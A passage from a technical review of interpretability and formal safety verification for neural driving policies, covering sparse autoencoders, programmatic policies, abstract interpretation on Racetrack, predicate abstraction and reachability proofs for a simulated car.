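where $l$ is the square, $S$ the set of time horizons and $\alpha$ the strength of the change. This could make the network expect a vehicle to cut in, for instance, or correct a prediction that had been wrong. The car's own plan changed in 36 of 59 scenes for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning policy and 40 of 64 for a third model that predicts the paths of many vehicles. This is evidence that the networks use their predictions when they plan. However, the "plan" is itself the reading of a second probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the cars would have driven more safely. Only 34 of the 181 scenes tested whether correcting a mistaken prediction repairs the plan.

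With probes, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for meaningful quantities without labels. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a layer of a large policy represents far more quantities than it has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, and rebuilds each output $x$ of the layer from only a few of them. In a common version, training minimises

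$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Researchers then look at the scenes in which an entry, called a feature, is active and try to name what it represents.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a planner with a single front camera. The features formed four groups, which matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The groups identified the intended route (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy. The planner receives the intended route as an input, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, the image alone accounted for 14% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with route and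 past motion for another 18.5%.

Editing the camera images to turn a green light red shifted a small set of features and changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. If these features control braking, increasing them directly should also make the car brake. Braking changed in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.17. All these tests used single plans, so they don't show how a modified network would drive.

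Motzkus and Bernhard measure how features affect the scores a planner gives to possible paths. They first estimate each feature's influence from the gradient, which is fast. For the most promising features, they then replace the value with its average over the data and measure how much the score actually changes. They report that suppressing features associated with errors improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights, without retraining.

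Tao and colleagues obtained a similar but smaller result. By changing selected features, they prevented simulated collisions in two scenes that they had chosen from the data used for fitting. On one of their two data sets, their method reproduced 67% of the variation in the layers' outputs, compared with 59% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The driving model may use some of the variation that their features don't capture.

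It is also unclear how much sparse autoencoders add to simpler tools. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites tests in which autoencoder features did not consistently outperform simple linear methods on probing tasks. Racetrack would be a good place to compare them, because researchers know every quantity that the network could have extracted. But sparse autoencoders are meant to separate things that a network has mixed together, and a network with so few things to represent may not mix them that way. Success on Racetrack therefore would not guarantee success on a camera-based model.

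### Small circuits

Instead of interpreting a finished network, developers can build one that is easier to read. In 2020, Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues introduced neural circuit policies, whose wiring is modelled on the nervous system of a small worm. Their lane-keeping network has 19 control neurons and 253 connections. Each neuron has a state $x$ that changes over time, roughly according to

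$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left(\frac{1}{\tau} + f\right)x + fA,$$

where $f$ is a positive number that depends on the neuron's inputs, and $\tau$ and $A$ are learned constants. A strong input makes $f$ large, which pulls $x$ toward $A$ and also makes the neuron react faster.

The circuit has only 19 neurons, so an engineer can plot each one's activity during a drive and see, for instance, which respond in left-hand bends. But its input comes from a conventional image network that reduces the camera picture to 32 numbers, and this network is as hard to interpret as any other. The circuit could run without the image network in a toy environment that supplies the state directly.

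### Policies written as programs

A policy can also be an ordinary computer program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained such policies for TORCS, a car-racing simulator with continuous motion. The programs read 29 sensors, such as engine speed and the car's distance from the centre of the track, and control steering and acceleration.

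The space of all possible programs is far too large to search, so the researchers first write a sketch, a template that restricts what a program may look like. Theirs allows if-then-else conditions that choose between PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID controller compares a sensor reading $r_t$ with a target. With the error $e_t = \text{target} - r_t$, it computes

$$u_t = c_1 e_t + c_2 \sum_{j=0}^{4} e_{t-j} + c_3\,(e_t - e_{t-1}),$$

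so it reacts to the present error, the accumulated error over the last five readings, and the latest change. The search has to find the conditions, the targets and the constants.

Searching directly for the program with the highest reward works badly, because a small change to a program can change its reward erratically. Verma and colleagues therefore train a neural network first and use it as a guide:

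1. The network drives a lap, and the program records its sensor readings and actions.
2. The search tries out simple programs that fit the sketch, tunes their constants to imitate the network, and keeps the one that earns the most reward on the track.
3. That program drives a lap, and the network supplies the action it would have taken at each moment. These examples join the data.
4. The search looks at programs with a similar structure, tunes their constants and picks the one closest to the network's actions.
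5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops rising.

As in DAgger, step 3 provides examples of how to recover from the program's own mistakes. Without this step, the search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a race. It also failed without the sketch.

One of the resulting programs controls the acceleration. It uses only two of the 29 sensors:

- If the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, the target for the engine speed is 0.44. Otherwise it is 0.40.
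- In both cases, the constants are $c_1 = 3.97$, $c_2 = 0.01$ and $c_3 = 48.79$.

A reader can see at once that the condition in this program can hardly matter. The track runs from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, so a car is within 0.001 of the centre only for brief moments. Lap times on the easier of two tracks support this, since a search without any conditions found a program that was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap.

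| Average lap time | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program found with the network's help | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | None within twelve hours |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. But it steered much more smoothly, with the standard deviation of its steering commands at most about a quarter of the network's on both tracks. It also completed races on four tracks it had not been trained on, while the network crashed on all four. When the two sensors the program depends on failed half the time, it covered 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network.

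Part of this robustness may come from driving more slowly, since a slower car has more time to correct its mistakes. Verma and colleagues did not test a network trained to drive at the program's pace. The program began as an imitation of the network, but their lap times differ so much that the program's rules are a poor guide to what the network does.

The program's simple form let Verma and colleagues prove properties of it automatically. For a steering program, they proved that if the car's sideways position changes by less than 0.006 in total over six consecutive steps, the steering command changes by less than 0.11 from one step to the next. They proved a similar limit of 0.49 for the acceleration program, given equally small changes in engine speed.

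The second limit is easy to check by hand. The latest-change term can contribute at most $48.79 \times 0.006 \approx 0.293$, and the present-error term $3.97 \times 0.006 \approx 0.024$. If the car crosses the 0.001 line between the two steps, the target jumps by 0.04, which adds $3.97 \times 0.04 \approx 0.159$. The accumulated error adds about 0.002. The total is 0.478, just below the proved limit. Nobody could do this calculation for the neural network, which had three layers of 600 units each. Verma and colleagues considered the network too large for the verification tools of the time.

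They also proved that the steering command always stays between about −101 and 101. They concede that this bound is of little use in TORCS, because the simulator limits commands to a much smaller range. None of these proofs shows that the car stays on the track, because they leave out how the car moves and where the walls are.

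## Proving safety on a grid track

Sampling can show that a network rarely crashes the car, but not that it never does. A proof covers every run from a given starting state, including those too rare to appear in a sample. Most of the proofs described here therefore don't assign noise a probability. At each step the chosen acceleration may work or fail, and the car has to stay safe either way.

This is much stricter than requiring a low crash probability. If any attempt to brake or turn may fail, then in some possible run they all fail, and the car drives straight until it hits a wall or crosses the goal line. At 20% noise, ten failures in a row have a probability of about one in ten million, but the possibility of such a run is enough to disprove safety. Proving that a car is safe on a winding track therefore requires limiting where noise can occur.

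### The program around the network

The network runs inside an ordinary program that stores the map, calculates the network's inputs, moves the car and checks for collisions. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (2021), Christakis, Eniser and colleagues studied a version of this program with about 400 lines of C. Its network has 14 inputs, nine outputs and 64 units in each hidden layer, almost the same shape as the standard Racetrack network.

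A tool that analyses only the program has to allow for the network returning any acceleration, including one that steers the car into a wall. Christakis and colleagues tried this with Crab, an existing program analyser, which could not prove any starting cell safe on any of the three standard maps, even with its most precise settings.

A tool that analyses only the network can't prove anything about crashes, because it has to allow for inputs that never occur on the map and doesn't model how acceleration moves the car. The car's state limits which inputs the network can receive, and the network's output limits where the car can go next, so a useful analysis has to pass information in both directions between the network and the model of the car.

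### Calculating with sets

Christakis and colleagues do this with abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* illustrates the idea with a shopping bill. Prices of €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35 add up to €14.20. Rounding each price up to a whole euro gives €16, which is easier to calculate and cannot be too low. A shopper with €20 therefore knows they have enough. A shopper with €15 gets a false alarm, because the rounded total is over budget even though the true total isn't.

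Abstract interpretation makes the same trade by calculating an over-approximation, a set that contains everything the program can do and possibly some things it can't. If the set contains no crash, the program cannot crash. A crash in the set may be real or may be there only because of the over-approximation.

The simplest sets to use inside a network are intervals, but they omit relations between units. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two hidden units both pass it on unchanged, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. With intervals, each hidden unit is known only to lie between 0 and 1, so the computed range for the difference is −1 to 1. The two network analysers in the study, DeepSymbol and Eran, reduce this loss of precision by also tracking linear relations between units.

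At the last layer, the analyser has an interval for each output. If three accelerations have outputs in [60, 75], [70, 82] and [10, 40], the third cannot be the highest, but either of the others could be. The analyser therefore returns the set containing the first two accelerations.

### The loop, step by step

The combined method, which Christakis and colleagues call neuro-aware program analysis, works as follows:

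1. Crab begins with one starting state.
2. It passes the set of possible network inputs to the network analyser.
3. The network analyser returns the set of accelerations that the network might choose.
4. Crab adds an acceleration of zero wherever noise is possible, moves the car in every way that remains, and checks for walls and the goal.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to 50 moves.

If every possibility ends at the goal, the method has proved that the car always arrives without crashing. If it rules out a crash but can't rule out that the car is still driving after 50 moves, it has proved only that the car doesn't crash in those 50 moves. A car that needs more than 50 moves to reach the goal counts as not having arrived.

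The sets can grow quickly. Suppose a car tries to brake and lands in column 5 at a horizontal speed of 1 if the action works, or in column 6 at a speed of 2 if it fails. Separate intervals for column and speed give "column 5 or 6" and "speed 1 or 2", which also allow two impossible states: column 5 at speed 2 and column 6 at speed 1. The network analyser has to include both in its next input set. If the network would respond to either with a different acceleration, the analysis has to consider that acceleration too, which leads to more impossible states.

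Christakis and colleagues give an example of the same loss when results pass from the network analyser back to Crab. Suppose a program numbers the car's moves from 0 to 7, and the network analyser finds that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. If Crab can store only a single interval, it has to store 1 to 7, which adds back moves 2 to 6 even though the network analyser ruled them out. Any of those moves may lead into a wall.

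This loss was large enough to prevent proofs on Racetrack. The researchers therefore switched Crab to Boxes, a representation that stores combinations of separate intervals. Boxes can record "1 or 7" exactly. It can also record "column 5 at speed 1, or column 6 at speed 2", which excludes the impossible cars in the earlier example.

Program analysers often summarise a large table by a few values. Summarising the map this way would reduce every cell to "road or wall", so every move would look dangerous. Because the map never changes during a drive, Christakis and colleagues had the analyser look up each possible cell individually.

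### How much of each map

Christakis and colleagues ran a separate analysis for every open cell of the three maps. The table gives the results for well-trained networks when DeepSymbol is the network analyser and noise can occur only when the car is more than three cells from any wall.

| Map | Starting cells | Goal proved | Average time per cell | Time for the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-small | 233 | 216 (93%) | 15 min | 1 h 21 min |
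| Barto-big | 549 | 455 (83%) | 19 min | 3 h 53 min |
| Ring | about 700 | 499 (about 70%) | 12 min | 2 h 58 min |

Whole maps were quick to analyse because a 48-core computer analysed many cells at once. Analysing the cells of Barto-small one after another would have taken about 58 hours. The network analysis took between 16% and 30% of the time, so most of the time went to analysing the 400 lines of ordinary code.

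Eran's results were similar, at 214, 459 and 485 cells. On Ring, Eran also ruled out a crash from 71 more cells but couldn't prove that the car arrives from them. DeepSymbol had 6 such cells. Eran was almost twice as fast as DeepSymbol on Barto-small but took more than 50% longer on Ring. Both tools are sound, so a cell counts as proved if either one succeeds, and Christakis and colleagues suggest running them in parallel.

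The 26 Racetrack variants in the study's title seem to include six tasks counted twice, once for each network analyser, which leaves 20 different combinations of map, network, noise and program.

### Noise, training and lookahead

These results depend on how close to the walls noise is allowed. Much of the road on Ring is only five cells wide, so even the middle lane is within three cells of a wall, and noise can hardly occur there. The proofs for those stretches mostly cover a car whose actions always work. Allowing noise closer to the walls reduced the number of proved cells on every map. The researchers did not try allowing noise everywhere, because they expected to prove nothing. In the crash-probability studies, actions could fail anywhere, so a proved cell on Ring may still have a high crash probability under those rules.

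In other variants, uncertainty came from the network instead of the road. The car could take any acceleration to which the network might give a confidence above 0.25, not only the one with the highest confidence. The confidences add up to 1, so at most three accelerations can actually exceed that threshold in any state. The share of cells proved with DeepSymbol still fell to 73% on Barto-small, 20% on Barto-big and about 28% on Ring. The shares were slightly higher with Eran, at 78%, 24% and about 29%.

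Christakis and colleagues generally proved fewer cells safe for less well-trained networks. They compared networks that collected more than 70%, about 50% and about 30% of the highest possible reward. The difference is partly because weaker networks actually crash from more places, which a sound method can't prove safe.

The analysis probably also works better on a well-trained network. If one acceleration has a much higher output than the rest, the output intervals don't overlap and the network analyser returns a single action. If several outputs are close, it has to return them all, and the set of possible cars grows with every move. A good network also reaches the goal in fewer moves, so fewer false possibilities build up. The evaluation does not separate these effects.

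On Barto-big, however, the method ruled out crashes from more cells for the poor network than for the moderate one. Christakis and colleagues suspect the reward is the cause. It punishes crashing more than getting stuck, so a network early in training may have learned only to avoid walls.

The last variation adds a safety check to the program. Before each move, the program simulates the car following the network for one or three more moves. If the car crashes in the simulation, the program reverses the network's chosen acceleration. The researchers tested this on Barto-small with a moderately trained network, since a good one would benefit less.

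Lookahead made some additional cells provable, but a check that makes a car safer can also make a proof about it harder to obtain. A few cells that were provable with one move of lookahead were no longer provable with three, because the analysis can lose more precision over a longer simulation. The average time per cell rose from 28 minutes without lookahead to 72 minutes with one move and 107 minutes with three. The network analysis took 11 to 12 minutes in each case, so almost all the additional time went into analysing the program.

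### What an unproved cell means

Christakis and colleagues colour a cell red if they cannot rule out a crash from it. The car can really crash from some red cells and the others are false alarms, but the colour doesn't distinguish them. A red cell can also be surrounded by cells proved safe, for instance because cars from the neighbouring cells never pass through it or do so only at a safe speed.

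Sampling can settle some of these cells. One run that hits a wall shows that the cell is unsafe, provided the run follows the same rules about noise. The cell remains undecided even if thousands of runs succeed.

An exact answer is also possible on these maps, because they have few enough states for a program to go through them all. Christakis and colleagues point out that the number of possible runs grows exponentially with the number of moves, which rules out checking runs one by one, but many runs pass through the same states. Working backwards from the goal, a program could mark the states from which every outcome reaches the goal in one move, then in two, and so on up to 50. This would settle whether each cell is safe and show how many red cells are false alarms, but the evaluation doesn't include this check.

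In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) listed all the states that a network's car can reach without noise on Barto-small from 1,000 random starting states. This took less than a second per network. For the plain game, neuro-aware program analysis is far slower and less exact than simple enumeration. But it works directly on C code and needs no list of states, which matters for programs with too many states to list. Christakis and colleagues say that their contribution is not about verifying Racetrack.

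### Grouping states by predicates

Vinzent and colleagues developed policy predicate abstraction for problems with too many states to list. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the state, such as "the car is in column 4 or beyond". The method groups states with the same answers to all the predicates, then analyzes the groups instead of single states.

A program called a solver checks whether the network's chosen action leads from any state in one group to a state in another. If it does, the method draws an arrow from the first group to the second. If no chain of arrows leads from a starting group to a group with unsafe states, the policy is safe. The arrows over-approximate the car's possible paths, because one arrow may start from a state that the previous arrow doesn't reach.

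In a small example, a one-lane road has cells 0 to 4, with a wall from cell 5 onward. The car has no momentum, and in each cell the network outputs "stop", "slow" (one cell forward) or "fast" (two cells forward). The car may start in any cell from 0 to 3.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's choice | slow | slow | slow | stop | fast |

The method begins with a single predicate, "the car is at cell 5 or beyond", which gives two groups, Road (cells 0 to 4) and Wall. The solver finds a possible crash, a counterexample to safety, because the network picks "fast" in cell 4, which can move the car from Road to Wall.

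It then checks whether the crash can really happen. The move is physically possible, since "fast" takes a car from starting cell 3 into the wall, but the network picks "stop" in that cell. The counterexample is spurious, meaning it exists only because cells 3 and 4 are in the same group.

The method separates cell 4 from the cells before it by adding the predicate "the car is at cell 4 or beyond". This gives three groups: cells 0 to 3, cell 4, and Wall. All permitted starts are in the first group, and the solver finds no transition out of it, because the network drives slowly as far as cell 3 and stays there. The policy is therefore safe from every permitted start, even though the network would drive into the wall from cell 4.

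The proof would fail without the network, because the track's rules allow a car in cell 3 to choose "fast". A counterexample can also be spurious for reasons that don't involve the network. For example, if the car could start only in cell 0, no single action could take it to the wall. The method would then work backwards from the crash. "Fast" hits the wall only from cell 3 or beyond, so the method would add "the car is in cell 3 or beyond" as a predicate.

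### Asking the network one question at a time

The solver's question is hard because each hidden unit's sum can be positive or negative. Two layers of 64 units have $2^{128}$ combinations, although a good solver rules out most of them without trying them. Vinzent and colleagues speed this up by first letting whole-number variables take fractional values. They can then use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks that can't restrict variables to whole numbers. If Marabou finds no solution, there is no arrow. If it finds one at, say, cell 3.4, the method searches cells up to 3 and cells from 4 on separately, and keeps splitting this way until it finds a whole-number solution or no solutions remain.

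Each question concerns a single decision, so it contains one copy of the network. Bounded model checking, an older approach, checks whether any run of a given length ends in a crash, so it needs a copy of the network for every move. In the 2022 experiments on Racetrack, it found runs of three moves that ended in a crash. With limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, it could check runs of up to 12 moves for networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, but only 7 moves for layers of 64.

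Runs were usually fastest with an intermediate number of predicates, because having few makes each group large and each question slow to answer, while having many creates too many groups. In this middle range, analyzing the car under the network's control could even be easier than analyzing all possible actions, because a car that follows one policy reaches far fewer groups.

On Racetrack, however, the grouping did not help. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues chose the predicates by hand and could prove nothing on Barto-small until the predicates distinguished every value of every variable, which left only one state in each group. This is probably because safety on a track often depends on one cell of distance or one unit of speed, so almost any group of several states includes both safe and unsafe ones.

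### The comparison with nuXmv

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the choice of predicates in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their tool starts with no predicates and adds them whenever it finds a spurious counterexample, as in the one-lane example. This is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique that they extended to counterexamples caused by the network's decisions. The procedure may take too long to be practical, but they proved that it always ends with a correct answer, because each round separates states that were grouped together before and the number of states is finite.

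They used three planning problems and left out Racetrack because enumeration solves it easily. In Blocksworld, the policy moves blocks between stacks and must not put too many on the table. In SlidingTiles, it moves the tiles of an eight-piece puzzle and must avoid certain positions. In Transport, a truck carries packages over a bridge with a weight limit. All the networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units.

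The researchers compared their tool with nuXmv, a widely used model checker, after translating the networks into nuXmv's input language. Their tool proved 14 of the 27 policies safe and 6 unsafe within the twelve-hour limit, and left 7 undecided. None of nuXmv's algorithms proved any policy safe.

nuXmv's best algorithm found unsafe runs 10 to 22 times faster than the main version of the new tool on three of the six unsafe policies, but the new tool was 11 to 190 times faster on the other three, all from Transport. An ordinary model checker may therefore be a good choice for someone who only wants to find a fault.

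nuXmv was not designed for networks, so the comparison shows the value of a specialised tool but not how this one ranks against other network verifiers. The new tool can also take much longer when the network's layers are wider. For one Blocksworld problem with four blocks, a proof took 6 minutes with layers of 16 units, 10 minutes with 32 and 7 hours with 64. All seven undecided policies had layers of 32 or 64 units.

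A smarter choice of predicates might reduce these times. When the network picks different actions in two states, the 2023 tool adds a predicate for every variable that differs between them, although the decision may depend on only one or two. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a method for explaining image classifiers to look for variables that can change within a given range without changing the decision, and adds predicates only for the others. This sometimes helped the proof, but not reliably, and no version was clearly best.

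### Proving bounds on a probability

A yes-or-no proof is of little use for a car that crashes once in a million runs, because it can only show that a crash is possible. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to probabilities. The user sets a limit, such as 30%, and the tool determines whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state can exceed it. If the model leaves some outcomes open without giving them probabilities, the tool assumes the worst case.

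A single unsafe path is no longer enough to refute safety, because it may be very unlikely. The tool has to collect paths until their probabilities add up to more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 30% and the tool finds two paths with a probability of 20% each. Their total exceeds the limit, but one path may be possible only from cell 0 and the other only from cell 3. Each starting cell then has only a 20% chance of following one of these paths, so the counterexample is spurious even though both paths are real. In that case the tool adds a predicate that separates the two starting cells.

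The tool can also search for the probability itself. The groups include everything the policy can do, so the highest probability calculated from them is an upper bound. Paths that the tool has confirmed give a lower bound. The tool adds predicates until the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart. The resulting interval holds with certainty, unlike one from sampled runs, and covers all the permitted starting states.

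The 2026 experiments used the same three planning problems, modified so that chance can cause the unsafe event, such as a block falling onto the table. The networks again had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. The tool finished 16 of 32 cases within twelve hours and 4 GB of memory, and in five more it narrowed the probability to a range less than 0.3 wide. For one Blocksworld policy with layers of 64 units, it placed the probability between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours.

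In ten of the 16 finished cases, the probability of reaching an unsafe state was at least 95%, so most of the completed proofs showed danger rather than safety. On Transport, the tool could only narrow the probability to between 10% and 100%. It still did much better than five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers, which together solved one of the 32 cases.

Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 experiments included a car on a track. Racetrack with traffic would be a natural next test, because it has too many states to list and the probabilities of its noise are already known. It is uncertain whether predicates could group those states usefully, because on the empty track nothing was proved until the predicates separated every state.

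## Proving safety with continuous motion

A car with continuous motion has infinitely many possible states, so a proof has to cover whole regions of them at once. The car also keeps moving between the network's decisions, along a path described by differential equations.

### A simple car

Much of the recent work uses a benchmark called the unicycle car, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe as part of a yearly competition for verification tools. The car's state consists of its position $(x, y)$, its heading $\theta$ and its speed $v$:

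$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \quad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \quad \dot\theta = u_2, \quad \dot v = u_1 + w.$$

Every 0.2 seconds, a network with one hidden layer of 500 units chooses the acceleration $u_1$ and the turning rate $u_2$. The disturbance $w$ is at most 0.0001. The car starts with $x$ between 9.5 and 9.55, $y$ between −4.5 and −4.45, a heading of 2.10 to 2.11 radians (about 120°) and a speed of 1.50 to 1.51. Within 10 seconds it has to reach a small box around the origin, almost at rest and facing along the $x$-axis.

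Reachability analysis follows all the possible cars together:

1. The tool starts with a set that contains every permitted starting state.
2. It bounds the network's outputs over that set.
3. It bounds where the car can go in the next 0.2 seconds, for every state in the set and every output within the bounds.
4. It encloses the result in a simple shape, such as a box, and repeats the process from step 2.

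If the car keeps its heading and speed for the first 0.2 seconds, its $x$-coordinate changes by $0.2\,v\cos\theta$. This change lies between −0.155 and −0.151, so $x$ ends up between 9.345 and 9.399. The range has widened from 0.050 to 0.054 because cars with different speeds and headings spread out, so none of the widening is error.

After 50 rounds, the tool has a sequence of sets. If one of them lies entirely inside the goal, every car arrives, and if none of them touches an unsafe region, no car is in one at the moments the sets describe. Otherwise the tool has proved nothing. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) labels the two results PROVEN and UNKNOWN. An UNKNOWN result may be a false alarm, like a red cell on Racetrack.

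### Bounding the network

If a ReLU unit's sum is positive for every state in the set, the unit is simply linear there, and if the sum is always negative, the output is always zero. The difficult units are those whose sum can have either sign. For a sum $z$ between −1 and 3, the tool can use two straight lines:

$$z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; 0.75\,(z + 1).$$

Combining such lines layer by layer gives bounds on each output of the network that are linear in the car's state $s$:

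$$\underline{W}s + \underline{b} \;\le\; \pi(s) \;\le\; \overline{W}s + \overline{b}.$$

The smaller the set of states, the fewer units can be either active or inactive within it. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) found only 7 such units out of 500 in a first pass over the unicycle benchmark. The network was therefore almost linear on the relevant sets, and most of the error came from approximating the car's motion.

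### Why the sets widen

The computed sets also widen for reasons unrelated to how real cars move. The most damaging is that a tool can discard information about how the network's output depends on the state. Suppose a controller steers the speed toward 1 by accelerating at $u = -2(v - 1)$, and $v$ lies between 1.5 and 1.6. After 0.2 seconds the new speed is $v + 0.2u = 0.6v + 0.4$, which lies between 1.30 and 1.36. A tool that stores only intervals first finds that $u$ lies between −1.2 and −1.0, then adds the intervals for $v$ and $0.2u$ and gets 1.26 to 1.40. The lower bound of 1.26 combines the lowest speed with the hardest braking, which the controller applies only at the highest speed.

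The true range of speeds shrinks by 40% per step, while the computed range grows by 40%. After ten steps, the true range is 0.0006 wide and the computed one is 2.9 wide. Linear bounds on the network avoid most of this overestimate because they keep $v$ in the formula, so the terms can cancel.

The shape of the sets adds more error, called wrapping error. When cars drive diagonally, the faster ones are farther along in both $x$ and $y$, so their positions form a slanted strip. An upright box around the strip includes two corners that no car can reach. For example, a square turned by 45° needs an upright box with twice its area.

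Curved functions such as $\cos\theta$ cause a further loss of precision, because the tool replaces them with simpler functions and adds a margin for the difference. Most tools use Taylor polynomials, which are accurate near one point but can be poor across a wide set. Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function across the whole set. For $1/(1+25x^2)$ between −1 and 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 was 30 million times as wide as necessary, while a Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree was 1.3 times as wide as necessary. The advantage is much smaller for sines and cosines, so a unicycle car would gain less than a controller with sharp switches between driving modes.

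A tool can reduce all these errors by analysing several time steps as one problem, with no boxes in between. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes the extreme case, one-shot reachability, where a single calculation covers the entire drive. The problem grows with every step it includes, so most tools compromise between this and analysing each step separately.

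### FABRIC: working from both ends

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward analysis by also working backward from the goal. For the unicycle car, FABRIC computes 47 steps forward from the start and 3 steps backward from the goal.

The forward part describes the network and the motion in a single optimisation problem. Each ReLU unit has a yes-or-no variable for whether its input is positive, and flat pieces bound each curved term of the motion from above and below. A solver then finds the smallest and largest possible values of each coordinate. FABRIC covers the 47 steps in four runs of ten steps and one of seven.

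The backward analysis is harder because a network can't simply run in reverse. To prove that the car reaches the goal, FABRIC needs a set of states from which every car is certain to arrive within the last three steps. The set can leave out some of these states, but it must not include any others. FABRIC first computes a box that contains every state from which the car could arrive. It samples points from the box, keeps those from which the car arrives, fits a smaller box among them, and uses a forward analysis to check that every car starting in the smaller box arrives. The proof is complete if the forward set after 47 steps lies inside this smaller box.

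For an unsafe region, the approximation has to include too many states rather than too few. FABRIC computes a set containing every state from which the car might enter the region in the last three steps, and the forward set must not overlap it.

| Hidden units | Forward analysis only | FABRIC: reaches the goal | FABRIC: avoids the unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,303 s | 281 s | 292 s |
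| 500 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| 1,000 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |

One forward analysis proves both properties, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. FABRIC's two runs together were still 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis. FABRIC was slower on an easier problem, a cart on a spring. On an aircraft problem, its two runs together took up to twice as long as forward analysis.

FABRIC's car also has a different task from the competition's. It has to reach a box around the point (2, 2) and avoid the origin, where the competition's car is supposed to stop. The published description of the problem limits the analysis to speeds between −1 and 1, but the car starts at 1.5. This may be a misprint. If the program used those limits, the backward analysis left out faster cars, and the proof that the car avoids the unsafe region would hold only if no car is still that fast after 47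 steps.

Three members of the FABRIC team later built CLIPPER, the tool in *Closing the Loop*. It uses the linear bounds described above and, when a set is too wide, splits it into cells and verifies each one separately. On the competition's unicycle task, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while the forward method that FABRIC builds on took 3,941. An older tool, CORA, took 13 seconds, probably because it stores slanted and curved sets while CLIPPER stores upright boxes. Two other tools reached no conclusion. On a cruise-control task without turning, CLIPPER took half a second and CORA took a minute.

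### Between two time steps

These FABRIC and CLIPPER results rely on Euler's method, a simplification that calculates the car's direction once every 0.2 seconds and moves the car in a straight line until the next step. A real car turns during that time. At a speed of 1.5 and a turning rate of 1 radian per second, the two paths differ by about $\tfrac12 \times 1.5 \times 1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.03$ after one step, and the starting box is only 0.05 wide. A proof for the simplified model may therefore fail for a car that moves continuously.

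The analysis can also miss a collision when the jumping car cuts across the corner of an obstacle between two steps. Cars on the older Racetrack could pass through thin walls in a similar way.

Xie and Alanwar explain how to close both gaps. At every step, the tool bounds the difference between the jump and the true motion and adds that bound to the set. It then computes another set to cover the times between steps. Their own proofs omit both corrections and apply only to the step-by-step model, although they use a far more accurate stepping formula than Euler's. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) works with continuous time from the start. Its method bounds the network's output at the beginning of each interval, then encloses the solutions of the differential equations while the controls stay constant.

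Even then, a ten-second proof does not show what happens after those ten seconds. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) set out to prove that a drone would follow its path indefinitely. CORA could handle the drone's motion but not unlimited time, and the network verifier Marabou could not handle differential equations. The paper had to replace the task with two simpler ones, the first without the drone's full motion and the second with a time limit.

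### Safe braking for all time

Another kind of proof covers driving for any length of time. Researchers first prove, without considering any network, that certain driving choices are always safe. They then check that the network never makes any other choice.

Suppose a car approaches a fixed obstacle at 30 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s², and makes a new decision at least every 0.5 seconds. If it has just decided to hold its speed, it may travel another $30 \times 0.5 = 15$ metres before it can brake. Braking takes $30^2/(2 \times 6) = 75$ metres, so the car needs 90 metres to stop.

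For a distance $d$ and any speed $v$, this gives a simple rule: the car may hold its speed only if

$$d > 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{12},$$

and otherwise it has to brake. Accelerating needs more room. At 2 m/s², the car covers 15.25 metres in half a second and reaches 31 m/s, from which it needs about 80.1 metres to stop, or 95.3 in total. So at 80 metres from the obstacle the car has to brake, at 92 it may also hold its speed, and at 100 it may accelerate. Such a set of permitted choices is called a control envelope.

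To prove that the rule works forever, it is enough to show that the car can always still stop, which means that $d > v^2/12$ remains true:

- If the car brakes at 6 m/s², $d$ and $v^2/12$ shrink by the same amount, so the condition stays true.
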